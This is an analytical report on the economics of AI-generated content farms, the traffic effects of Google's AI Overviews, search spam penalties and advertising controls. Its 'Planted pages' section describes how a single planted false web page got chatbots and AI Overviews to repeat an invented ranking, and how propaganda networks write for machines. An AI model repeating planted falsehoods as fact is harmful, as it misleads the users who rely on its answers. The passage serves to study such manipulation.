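Some of the French sites have well-known owners. In November 2026 Google removed nine of the largest from Discover, according to Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). Le Fil IA is a machine-written news service that publishes without human review, but it credits the report to Next. Three of the nine sites belong to Reworld Media, a large magazine publisher. A subcontractor produced four others, which used web addresses belonging to the newspapers *Ouest-France* and *20 Minutes*. Acrimed separately reports that a journalist challenged *Ouest-France* for hosting a machine-written site, whose articles also appeared in the newspaper's environment section.

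Newspapers risk their reputations, but the damage may be slow and spread over everything they publish, while the subcontractor earns money from each page. Google emailed one of the publishers, citing "major spam problems" and repeated or flagrant violations. The publishers must thoroughly revise their content before they can ask to return.

### How these cases came to light

These cases are a biased sample. Demand Media had to publish its accounts under stock market rules, CNET was famous enough to attract scrutiny, Ward boasted, and Vujinović answered an email. Reporters would be unlikely to find an owner who generated ten thousand glossary entries, earned $40 and gave up, because that owner would have nothing newsworthy to tell them and they would have no reason to look.

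Of the 8,900 sites on Manach's French list in December 2025, only 251, or 2.8%, had ever been among the thousand that Discover recommended most. Médiamétrie could measure 231 of those, and its panel members visited 186 of them between January and October. Of those 186, 87% had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month. If each visitor opened three pages, a site just below that limit would earn around $3,750 a month at $5 per thousand views. Many of the 8,649 sites that were never in Discover's top thousand may earn almost nothing from advertising, although some exist only to hold links.

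Operators also have reasons to exaggerate. Ward's post advertised his services, and some French site owners sold video tutorials on how to "hack" Discover. Others can then repeat an exaggeration as fact. Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, an award entry about her reporting, states that one man in Serbia operates over 2,000 sites, although Knibbs herself had advised listeners to treat that number skeptically. Other successful owners stay quiet because publicity can hurt their business, as Causal's fall suggests. Manach keeps his list secret because owners often move to new web addresses once someone exposes them.

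The table sets the cases side by side. An asterisk marks a figure that comes only from the operator.

| Case | Cost of a page | Output | Audience | Income | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Media | $5 to $20 for the writer | 3 million eHow articles* | 57 million eHow visitors in July 2011 | $324.9 million in 2011, from all its businesses* | No count |
| CNET explainers | Unknown | 77 articles* | Unknown | Unknown | 41 articles corrected* |
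| Causal | Unknown | 1,800 articles* | 490,000 visits a month*; outside estimates are higher | Unknown | Several, including an invented Excel feature |
| Vujinović | Unknown | 2,000 sites*; a few dozen confirmed | Unknown | $100,000 a year from one site* | No count |
| French news sites | Unknown | 18,000 sites | 23 million people in April 2026, on 232 sites | $2 million in three months from one English-language site, according to Manach | Many false stories, no rate |

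No row has both an income and an error rate for the same pages, so the cases can't show whether checking would have been profitable. They also can't show what a typical profit is. The known errors are also a biased sample, because people report mistakes that are easy to spot or amusing to retell, such as the story of a giant dodo under the Antarctic ice, which Manach also found on Discover. A guide that confuses APR with APY attracts much less attention. Only CNET had somebody review every page, but those reviewers worked for the publisher.

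A single case can still disprove a general claim. The Causal case shows that unreviewed pages can attract a large audience on a subject that a specialist already covers well, and the CNET case shows that errors can survive editing at a company with a reputation to protect. CNET could also have measured part of what is missing from the table. After January 2023 it had 41 corrected explainers and 36 that needed no correction, all produced with the same tool and published in the same section. Comparing search visits to the two groups before and after the corrections would have given a first estimate of whether making a reference page more accurate changes its Google ranking.

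## Field studies of AI answers as rival and customer

AI answers compete with every reference page, accurate or not, because a reader satisfied with an answer has no need to open its sources. They also create new demand for reference pages, because the software that writes them draws on such pages. A site owner may publish pages for the software to cite even if few people will open them.

Most of the evidence concerns AI Overviews, the AI answers that Google shows on its ordinary results pages, usually at the top. Google made them standard for American users in May 2024.

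### Lost clicks

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025) was an early measurement of clicks on Google's results pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyze the same data more closely in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. Software recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. About 18% of those searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

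But searches with and without overviews differ in other ways. People who type a question, for example, might click less often anyway. Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the wording and length of the query and for each person's habits, and the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an overview appeared.

According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Google dismissed the study as using "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The study does have a real weakness, because the researchers identified the searches with overviews by repeating them all on April 10 and 11, weeks after some of the originals. Some results pages had probably changed by then, but misclassifying searches at random usually makes a gap look smaller than it is.

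Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, provide stronger evidence because they hid overviews from randomly chosen participants. They had 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer install an extension for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google's usual pages. Over 95% of both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

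Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people made 0.61 clicks to outside websites when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when they could see it, a fall of 38%. On searches without an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should if the extension changed nothing else. A June revision puts the fall at 39.8%, as PPC Land reports. Averaged over all searches, the loss is smaller:

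0.42 × (0.61 − 0.38) ≈ 0.10 clicks per search

That is about 16% of the clicks people would otherwise have made. The percentage will rise if Google shows overviews more often.

The experiment's participants seem to have clicked far more than Pew's, but Pew recorded only the next page someone opened after each visit to a results page, while Agarwal and Sen counted every click to an outside site during a search. The proportional falls in clicks, 47% in Pew's study and 38% in the experiment, are easier to compare.

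In the experiment, people who had seen overviews stayed no longer on the sites they opened and were no less likely to go straight back, which does not support Google's argument that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Hiding overviews also did not change how people rated the quality of the information they found. Those ratings are weak evidence about accuracy for reference questions, because readers can rarely tell a wrong definition from a right one. A second experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found fewer referrals to publishers and no better experience for users, according to its title in the references of *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026).

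The remaining 295 participants had to use AI Mode, a version of Google search that works like a chatbot. They clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people with the usual pages. But many of them dropped out or found a way around it, so those who stayed were probably the ones who minded it least.

### Definitions and how-to questions

Wikipedia provides the best estimate for reference pages alone. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search-engine visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Google had not yet made overviews standard in the main German- and French-speaking markets. After May 2024, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month. An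 earlier version of the study reported a loss of about 15%, which some later papers still cite.

A 5% loss of traffic is compatible with the much larger fall in the experiment. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If nobody elsewhere saw overviews, and each overview cut clicks by 40%, a 5% loss would mean that overviews appeared on about a third of the American searches that would have led to Wikipedia.

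| Study | Population | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 American adults, March 2025 | Searches with and without an overview | Clicks on results in 8% and 15% of visits |
| Agarwal and Sen | 770 American desktop users, early 2026 | Overviews visible or hidden at random | 0.38 and 0.61 clicks per search |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | About 500,000 Wikipedia articles, December 2023 to December 2024 | English articles against German and French ones | About 5% fewer visits from search |

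Other studies separate lookup questions only roughly. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 71% of searches were informational, meaning the person wanted to know something rather than buy something or reach a particular site. Hiding overviews added 0.26 clicks per informational search that would have had one. They found no clear effect on other kinds of search, but had fewer of them to study. In Pew's data, the fall in clicks was not clearly different for queries that began with a question word.

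A reference page's losses also depend on how often its readers' searches produce an overview. In spring 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending Google searches for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Overviews appeared for 84% of queries beginning with "how" and 61% of those beginning with "what", but for only 9.5% of queries that were not questions. If an overview cuts clicks by 40%, a page that answers "how" questions loses about a third of its search visits, and a page that answers "what" questions loses about a quarter.

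"Lrtsjerk meaning" is a two-word query not phrased as a question. Such queries produced an overview only 3.4% of the time, but half of all the searches concerned sports, so many of the two-word queries were presumably names of teams and players. The rate for two-word definition queries could be much higher.

A page that drew 500 visits and earned $2.50 would earn about $1.67 after losing a third of its visits, still more than 80 times the two cents it cost to generate. The loss alone therefore gives an owner little reason to stop publishing such pages, though pages that were barely profitable would no longer be worth generating.

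### What a citation is worth

A citation in an AI answer earns a site little advertising money. In Pew's study, a thousand visits to pages with overviews led to about ten clicks on cited sources. Chapekis and colleagues looked at up to three sources per overview, so each source got about three visits, worth less than two cents at $5 per thousand visits. Agarwal and Sen found that citations supplied about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with overviews, a thousand searches would produce about 30 clicks, or five cents for each of three sources. A page that costs two cents to produce would have to appear in roughly 400 to 1,200 overviews to recover that cost from citations.

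The programs that collect pages for AI companies don't view advertisements either, and their visits cost the site's owner money. An owner who depends on advertising therefore gains little when AI answers use the site's pages.

AI answers that draw on a site are more useful to its owner if the owner has something to sell. A company that publishes a list of the best products in its field and puts its own first gains whenever an AI answer repeats the recommendation, even if nobody opens the page. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) mentions brands that already do this with machine-written lists. Like the owner of the repair guide that earned commissions, such a company would lose money by correcting its page.

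Whether a site gets cited also depends on luck. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) finds that AI Overviews change more than ordinary results when someone repeats a search. Their sources also differ substantially from those in ordinary search, which may give little-known sites a chance to appear. But a site cited in one answer may be missing from the next, and most editing methods Puerto and colleagues tested did not help.

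### Machine-written sources in AI answers

Allaham and Diakopoulos measured how often AI answers cite machine-written pages. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment. The questions came from people who had used AI search tools, and some asked for simple facts, such as who the first American president was or whether two medicines can be taken together. The answers cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram's detector classed 3,056 of those, or 16%, as machine-written.

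| Service | Sources cited per answer | Share of sources flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% |

At these rates, a typical Copilot answer cites about two machine-written pages and a ChatGPT answer about one. The shares for individual services are probably too low because they seem to be percentages of all the sources each service cited, including those whose text the researchers could not extract. By subject, health had the highest share (16.3%), followed by the environment (13.3%) and politics (11%).

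The detector also misses machine-written text. It made no mistakes on 400 test texts, half of them newly generated. But when Allaham and Diakopoulos tried it on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI articles, it missed 31%. If all 105 really were machine-written and the detector did equally badly on the cited sources, the true share is

0.16 / 0.69 ≈ 0.23

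or nearly a quarter. The gap between the two tests is a warning about the other studies that rely on Pangram, since articles on working websites may be harder to classify than texts generated for a test.

Many of the flagged pages came from sources other than content farms, including Reddit, an American government archive of medical research and the *Times of India*. The 25 most-cited sites supplied only 2.9% of the flagged pages, and most of the sites with a flagged page had just one. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the pages were accurate.

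Sixteen percent is close to the 14% of articles in Google's results that Graphite found to be machine-written in 2025. The questions and the standards for counting a page differ, but the similarity suggests that the machine-written share of pages cited in AI answers mostly reflects the share in search results, though Copilot may be an exception.

### Whether the cited page supports the answer

A language model may misreport even a sound source. To measure this, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery had software split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. People who reviewed 100 of the software's verdicts agreed with 98.

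The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. They did not mention 7.0% of them, contradicted 2.7% and gave conflicting information about 1.4%. An average overview contained 13 claims, so one or two would lack proper support. About 42% of overviews had no such claims.

The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11%, because the researchers did not collect the text of cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and similar sites. If those pages supported every claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the software read them.

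These figures measure whether an overview matches its sources, not whether its claims are true. An overview that accurately repeats an invented definition from a content farm would get a perfect score. Health overviews did well on this test, with 94.8% of claims supported. But Hu and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Chapekis and colleagues describe, found that overviews on baby care and pregnancy gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. The two findings are compatible because an overview can match its sources and still leave out a warning.

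Xu and colleagues also used published ratings to compare the credibility of sites cited in the overview with that of the other results on the same page. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged 0.73 and the other results 0.61. Much of the difference comes from social media posts further down the page. The top three ordinary results were slightly more credible than the cited sites, so the overview doesn't offer more credible sources to a reader who normally opens one of those results. The ratings covered only 60% of the cited links, and a new content farm would probably be unrated and so would not lower the average.

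### Planted pages

Publishing a falsehood is a more direct way to test whether AI answers will repeat it. In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. The page put Germain first and cited a South Dakota championship that does not exist. In an article reprinted by the Namibian Sun, Germain reports that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, though they sometimes noted that it might be a joke. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

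*Poisoning AI Training Data*, by Schneier, quotes the experiment at length, but the speed of the result suggests that the error came from web search rather than training. Companies take much longer than a day to train and release a model, while software that searches the web can find a new page within hours. The error may therefore disappear once the page does, unless other sites have copied it.

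Germain chose a question that no other page answered, so the software had nothing to compare with the false page. Similarly, a chatbot that searches the web for a garbled word like "lrtsjerk" would find only pages that define it. Germain's test does not show that a single false page could displace the correct explanation of compound interest, and one page is too few to estimate a failure rate.

Propaganda networks do something similar on a much larger scale. *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”*, Gorchinskaya's essay for the Reuters Institute, describes a network that by one estimate publishes three million false articles a year. It also cites a NewsGuard study in which ten leading chatbots repeated Russian propaganda about a third of the time. That rate depends on which questions NewsGuard asked, so it is a poor guide to ordinary lookups. But it suggests that a publisher who doesn't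 need visits can succeed by writing for machines.

### Which sites lose more

AI answers could shrink content farms by taking away their visitors, but they could do more harm to careful publishers, whose pages cost more to produce. Suppose two how-to pages would each draw 2,500 visits and earn $12.50. One cost two cents to generate, and the other cost $10.02 because a person checked it. If both lose a third of their visits, each earns $8.33. The unchecked page still makes a profit of $8.31, but the checked one loses $1.69. The checked page's owner would leave it up because it is already paid for, but would have no reason to commission another.

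This example assumes that both pages lose the same share of visits, which the experiment offers some support for. When an overview appeared at the top of the page, clicks per search fell 48% for the first ordinary result, from 0.23 to 0.12, and 47% for all results, from 0.60 to 0.32. Machine-written pages are rarer in first place than lower down, so human-written pages probably lose more visits in total, but not a larger share. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also assume equal proportional losses in their model.

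Publishers that employ editors have clearly lost visits. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that news sites' visits from search were broadly stable until May 2024 and then declined, though Google also changed its ranking that August. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of premium publishers that found a median year-on-year fall of 10% in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025. They also report that a travel blog, The Planet D, closed after losing 90% of its traffic. People Inc. has lost visits too, but it has other sources of income that few small reference sites have.

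There is no comparable evidence that content farms are shrinking. DoubleVerify's count of advertising requests from low-quality AI pages has grown, and so has the audience of French machine-written news sites. However, DoubleVerify's count could have risen because the company got better at recognizing such pages, and the French sites find many of their readers through recommendation feeds, which AI answers do not replace. These figures therefore don't show what has happened to farms that depend on lookup questions.

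Agarwal and Sen may already have the data to find out, because their extension recorded which links people clicked. They could run an AI detector on those sites and compare how many visits machine-dominant sites and other sites gained when the overviews disappeared.

Careful publishers may also choose to keep their pages out of AI answers. McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, point out that sites containing misinformation are far less likely than others to block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. Suppose 16 of every 100 citable pages are machine-written and a third of the other 84 become unavailable. The machine-written share then rises from 16% to 22% (16 of 72), even if no one publishes a new page.

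McKay and Spina expected this to happen quickly. Cloudflare, which serves about 30% of the 10,000 largest sites, planned to block AI collection by default on pages with advertisements starting September 15, 2026. McKay and Spina wrote that this would remove up to 30% of the top sites from AI Overviews. That is an upper limit because some pages carry no advertisements and site owners can change the default. Repeating Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit would show whether the machine-written share has risen since then.

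### Advertising in AI answers

Google and OpenAI have put advertising in their AI products, while Anthropic has not. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a company that decides, for each question, whether to include an advertisement in its answer. Advertisements bring in money at once but make people more likely to leave. Answers without them build up the experience that leads people to subscribe. The company should include an advertisement only if

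chance that the reader uses the answer × advertising revenue > future income lost

Suppose an advertisement pays two cents and 80% of readers would use the answer, for an expected 1.6 cents per reader. The company should leave the advertisement out if doing so makes one reader in 10,000 take out a $200 subscription, which is worth two cents per reader. Competition strengthens the case for leaving advertisements out, because dissatisfied users can easily switch. In simulations, companies with many advertisements earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers.

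The model suggests that an answer service has more to lose than a content farm, which rarely expects its readers to return. But users in the model react to advertisements, not to errors, and the prospect of repeat business gives a service a reason to be accurate only if users find out about its mistakes.

Google also has less reason than a content farm to answer a question that has no answer. A farm earns nothing unless it publishes a page, but Google can sell advertisements on a results page with or without an overview. Google showed no overview for 86% of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding overviews made no measurable difference to clicks on sponsored links, so Google does not appear to gain or lose much advertising income by answering a given search. The incentive could be different for a company that earned commissions on the products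 its answers recommended.

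## Before-and-after evidence on search penalties

AI answers reduce a content farm's traffic, but Google can cut off nearly all of it by ranking the site lower or removing it from search results. Automated systems make most of these decisions, and Google updates them several times a year. Less often, a human reviewer imposes a "manual action" on a site. Google then notifies the owner, who can ask for a review.

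A penalty can reach every page on a site. Google generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the rest of its site, so an owner can't easily escape by adding pages, but can cheaply start a new site. Suppose the glossary of ten thousand entries, which cost $200 to generate, would earn its $25,000 over five years, or about $417 a month. If the web address costs $15, the site covers its costs in about two weeks, or in about five months if it draws only a tenth of the expected visits while it is new. If a penalty wipes out its traffic after a year, the owner still has a profit of nearly $4,800 and can build a replacement for $215. The owner mainly loses the time the replacement takes to climb the rankings.

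The threat of a penalty makes checking worthwhile only if checked sites are less likely to receive one:

fall in the chance of a penalty × income at risk > cost of checking the whole site

Automated checks would cost $1,000 for this glossary. With the full $25,000 at risk, they are worth the cost if they lower the chance of a penalty by more than four percentage points. Human checks would cost $100,000, more than the site could earn. Checking does not lower the chance of a penalty if Google's systems can't distinguish checked pages from unchecked ones.

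Google tries to make it harder for site operators to start again. Its rules prohibit creating multiple sites to hide the scale of an operation, and since September 2024 it has warned that trying to circumvent its rules can itself lower a site's rank, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies* (2024). To enforce this, Google has to connect the new site with the old one, which should be easy when both use the same AdSense account but much harder when the sites carry no advertising.

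### Panda

In February 2011 Google released Panda, a ranking change targeting sites that copied others or offered readers little of value. Search Engine Land's *Lookback* (2024) reports that it affected the results of 11.8% of American searches. That August, Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that it noticeably changed the results of 6% to 9% of searches in most other languages.

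These percentages measure how widely the results changed, not whether they improved. Google said its "scientific evaluation data" showed an improvement but gave no figures. Outsiders could more easily see which companies were hurt, including Demand Media, whose effort to find better-qualified writers may have made eHow's guides more accurate.

Panda also demoted sites that were not content farms. Wikipedia's *Google Panda* describes forums full of complaints that sites with copied articles now ranked above the original publishers. Owners who lost visits had a reason to complain whether or not they deserved the loss, but Google did ask the public for examples. It also published questions to help owners judge their own sites, but these gave only general advice and did not explain why a particular site had been demoted.

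### How long improvements last

*A Longitudinal Investigation of SEO Spam in Search Engines* (Bevendorff and Wiegmann, 2024) tracked the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most high-ranking reviews earned commissions through affiliate links. As Search Engine Roundtable (2024) pointed out, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start, while the quality of the text declined in all three search engines. The findings were more mixed than 404 Media's headline, *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*, suggested.

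The study also found that ranking updates, especially Google's, had only a "temporary positive effect". A temporary loss may not change an owner's decision much. If an update halves a site's visits for three months, the owner loses an eighth of the year's income, which is $625 out of $5,000 for the glossary above.

This evidence predates Google's 2024 rules on mass-produced content, and it covers people choosing products, not looking up definitions. Text quality and affiliate links are also weak indicators of whether a review is true.

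### The March 2024 rules

In March 2024, Google replaced its rule against automatically generated spam with one on scaled content abuse, so it no longer needs to establish that a machine wrote the pages (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). A separate rule covers people who buy expired domains for their old reputation, as Vujinović does. Another, on site reputation abuse, covers third-party pages that use a respected site's reputation to rank.

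Google released these rules alongside a core update, a broad revision of its ranking systems. It said the revised systems might demote sites made mainly to match very specific searches, a description that fits the lrtsjerk pages well. Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained* reports that Google also manually penalized many sites with excessive AI-generated and low-grade content that month.

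In Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), the company predicted 40% less low-quality, unoriginal content in its results. In April it raised the figure to 45%. But the figure combines the March changes with work that began in 2022. If the earlier work had already removed 30%, for example, the March changes removed only about 21% of what was left:

1 − 0.55 / 0.70 ≈ 0.21

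Google did not say how much low-quality content there was at the start or how it measured the decline. The figure concerns quality and originality, so it can't be converted into an error rate.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) reports on Google's results for the same queries, collected from October 2023 onward. Google completed three core updates and two spam updates during the study, probably including those of March 2024, and these had no large effect on the average quality of the sites in the results. However, on average, only 35.7% of the addresses that Google returned for a query in October 2023 were still in the results the following March.

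This doesn't necessarily contradict Google. If 2% of results were low-quality, removing 45% of them would leave 1.1%, a change too small to move an average much. The researchers warn that averages may hide larger changes for some queries. Most pages in the sample disappeared within five months, so a site's disappearance is weak evidence of a penalty.

The audits of machine-written text do not settle the matter either. Graphite counted machine-written articles in Google's results in May 2024 and June 2025, both after the March update, so it had no earlier figure for comparison. Even a reliable rise between the two counts would not prove that the rules had failed, because far more machine-written pages were competing for places by 2025.

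### Spam updates since 2025

Google released at least five spam updates between August 2025 and September 2026 but has published very little about them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026) describes the June update as seemingly more widespread than usual, but Google called it only "a normal spam update". The August 2026 update came with no blog post and no new categories of spam.

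According to Search Engine Roundtable (2025), the August 2025 update did not target link spam or site reputation abuse. A farm built to host paid links could therefore have lost rank for mass-producing pages, but not for selling links.

Outsiders have also found it harder to measure the effects. During the August 2025 update, Google stopped supporting a setting that let tracking software request more results per page. Search Engine Roundtable found it almost impossible to follow the update after about September 10.

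A bigger problem is that Google has served altered result pages to suspected trackers since September 2026. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an Ahrefs estimate that these make up 5% to 20% of pages, depending on the tracking company. On these pages, social media and forum sites have replaced the sites that companies were tracking. A tracking company could therefore record that a content farm has vanished from results where readers still see it, and wrongly attribute this to the September 2026 spam update.

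A site owner's visitor counts avoid this problem but can still be hard to interpret. *User First Intelligence* measured traffic that peaked on the day of the September update and then declined. The update may have caused the decline, but the study could not separate its effect from changes that occur as Google finishes indexing a site.

According to PPC Land (2026), Google clarified in May 2026 that its rules cover AI answers in its search engine as well as ordinary results. The rules therefore apply to pages published for AI Overviews to cite, though other companies' chatbots don't have to follow them.

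### Whether penalties explain the plateau

Graphite hypothesizes that the machine-written share of new articles leveled off because such articles do badly in search. If this is right, penalties may have reduced the supply of machine-written pages as well as their visibility. The main support for the hypothesis is that the leveling off is consistent with the articles' poor search performance.

*More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, an October 2025 study by Graphite, dated the plateau from May 2024, two months after the new spam rules. Graphite has since replaced that study and, with more data and three detectors instead of one, now dates the plateau from early 2025, almost a year after the rules. Even the original date would not have shown that penalties caused the plateau, because Google also made AI Overviews standard for American users in May 2024.

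The share can also stay constant while the number of articles changes. If AI answers make publishing less profitable and human-written and machine-written articles each fall from 100 to 60 a day, the machine-written share stays at 50%. Site owners may also have begun editing their machine-written drafts. If Graphite's detectors miss edited drafts, the measured share could level off even if the use of language models kept growing.

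The costs don't fit the hypothesis very well either. A page that costs two cents to make still earns 25 cents, at $5 per thousand visits, if worse rankings cut its visits from 500 to 50. Poor search performance would discourage the owner of such pages only if most of them got almost no visits, which may be true of many new sites. A much smaller drop in visits could discourage a company that edits each article by hand.

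Graphite's studies also use each other as support. Its search study treats the small rise from 12% to 14% as probably not meaningful, partly because the machine-written share of new articles had leveled off. Its study of new articles cites the search study to explain that leveling off. Tracking individual sites would give better evidence, by showing whether those whose rankings fell later published fewer machine-written articles than similar sites whose rankings held.

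### Rules about value, not truth

A site can break Google's rule on scaled content abuse without publishing any errors. If an owner has a language model paraphrase ten thousand correct dictionary definitions to attract search visits, Google could demote them all because they are unoriginal and add little. Forty polished guides with wrong drug doses, however, might not count as scaled, and an invented definition of "lrtsjerk" is original even though it is false.

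Some of Google's examples come closer to covering inaccuracy. One describes pages that contain search keywords but make little or no sense to a reader. Each lrtsjerk definition makes sense on its own, however, and a reader notices the problem only by comparing them. A different rule covers sites that promise an online dictionary but lead visitors to deceptive advertisements, so a site that supplies definitions does not break it, even if the definitions are wrong.

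An owner worried about a penalty may therefore gain more from rewording pages than from checking them for errors. Rewording an entry with a language model costs about two cents, a fifth of the price of an automated check. Penalties can still improve accuracy indirectly if pages that seem low in value are also wrong more often. None of the before-and-after studies tested this, because none checked the claims on the pages that rose and fell in the search rankings.

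Careful owners also lose the most from mistaken penalties. Generating 1,800 pages, the number on Exceljet, costs $36 at two cents each. Checking that many by hand at $10 each costs $18,000, on top of the writing. A farm can abandon its pages after a demotion, but a specialist could lose the value of ten years' work on a site.

Barry Schwartz, who covers search for Search Engine Land, writes that spam updates will always hit some sites that do not spam. Google has not said in its announcements how often this happens. Site owners can request a review of a manual action, but if an automated system demotes their site, they have to guess why. After the March 2024 update, Google invited owners to comment through a form until the end of May. It said their feedback might help improve its ranking systems generally, but did not promise to restore anyone's site.

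### The European competition case

European competition law has limited one of Google's penalties. On November 13, 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's rule on site reputation abuse. The investigation falls under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest online platforms. The Commission was concerned that the rule affected a common and legitimate way for publishers to make money, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Many newspapers, for example, host coupons or product reviews that a partner company produces.

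Google called the case misguided but faced a possible fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026, Google announced in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that manual actions under this rule would no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the partner's pages as separate from the rest of the site, so that they eventually rank on their own merits.

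Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, distinguishes between demoting a page and withdrawing the advantage it gets from its host. For cheap machine-written pages on a newspaper's web address, withdrawing the advantage may be enough, because once Google ignores the newspaper's reputation, the pages must compete with every other new site. But the owner can keep the advantage until Google withdraws it, and Google has not said how long that takes.

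The case limits what Google can do about content farms that use established names, as some of the French networks do. It does not cover scaled content abuse, so Google can still penalize an ordinary content farm anywhere in Europe.

The change also gives researchers a comparison group, which the earlier updates lacked. The same page can now carry a penalty for readers in Boston but not for readers in Berlin. If its search visits fell by 80% in the United States and 30% in Germany, the difference would be a rough estimate of the manual action's effect. Researchers would need the publishers' own visitor counts and pages with enough readers in both countries. The result would apply only to partner content on established sites.

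### Discover and reader reports

A search penalty matters less to owners who get their readers elsewhere, as the French news networks do through Google Discover. Some owners may have moved to Discover because ranking in search became harder, but nobody has traced individual farms making that move. They could equally have chosen Discover because a single popular article there can earn a great deal within days, before any penalty takes effect.

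Google also revises Discover. Purecontent's *Google’s March 2026 Spam Update Completes in Under 24 Hours* (2026) mentions a core update focused on it in February 2026. The French machine-written sites nevertheless had a larger audience in April 2026 than in October 2025. If the update had reached France by then, it may have slowed their growth but did not stop it. Glossaries have little to gain from Discover anyway, because few people want definitions they haven't searched for.

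Kagi, a paid search engine, relies partly on its users to find AI-generated pages. Since November 2025, they have been able to report suspected ones through a feature called SlopStop. According to Kagi's *SlopStop*, staff review each report, usually within a week. They lower a whole domain in the rankings if it is mostly AI-generated, typically more than 80% of its pages. If the domain is mixed, they only label the page. Users can report a mistaken label, which leads to another review.

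One report can lead Kagi to act against a whole domain, so it does not need a complaint about each entry. But the penalty depends on who wrote the pages, regardless of their accuracy, so an accurate machine-written glossary loses rank and an inaccurate human-written one does not. A site that mixes old human-written guides with new machine-written ones may also keep its position. Kagi's *Introducing SlopStop* (2025) describes plans for a large database of machine-written domains, but reports no measurements of whether the feature reduces how many of them readers see.

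Kagi notes that pages it has lowered may still appear, especially for specific queries. Any search engine that relies on demotion has this problem, because demotion only changes the order of results. If every page about "lrtsjerk" is invented and Google lowers all of them equally, readers see the same list as before. Google once had another option for such searches, a banner warning that the results might be poor. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* found that Google applied the banner inconsistently. Of the 301 queries in the study that triggered it in October 2023, 154 no longer did the following March. Google later discontinued the banner.

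## Advertising controls and legal duties

Besides losing visitors from Google, a content farm can lose its advertising revenue if advertising companies refuse to deal with it. Programmatic advertising passes through a network that admits the site, an exchange that lists its ad space for sale, and software that bids on behalf of an advertiser. The company running any of these can refuse a content farm. Refusal hurts farms that depend on advertising, but not those that sell links or earn commissions.

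### Where the money can stop

An advertising network has the most direct control, because a site without an account carries none of its advertisements. Google Ads served 356 of the 393 advertisements in NewsGuard's 2023 survey of junk news sites, so Google could have stopped nine-tenths of them. Refusing such sites would cost Google revenue, because it keeps about 32 cents of each dollar that advertisers spend through Google Ads. A glossary that earns its owner $25,000 therefore brings Google nearly $12,000. Google would lose much less than that by closing the account if the advertisers spent the money on other sites in its network.

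A network could not afford to check all ten thousand entries of that glossary by hand, but it could check 20 of them for $200. If one entry in ten is wrong, a sample of 20 will contain at least one error 88% of the time. A sample from a careful site with one wrong entry in fifty would also contain an error 33% of the time, so the network would need a bigger sample or some tolerance for mistakes.

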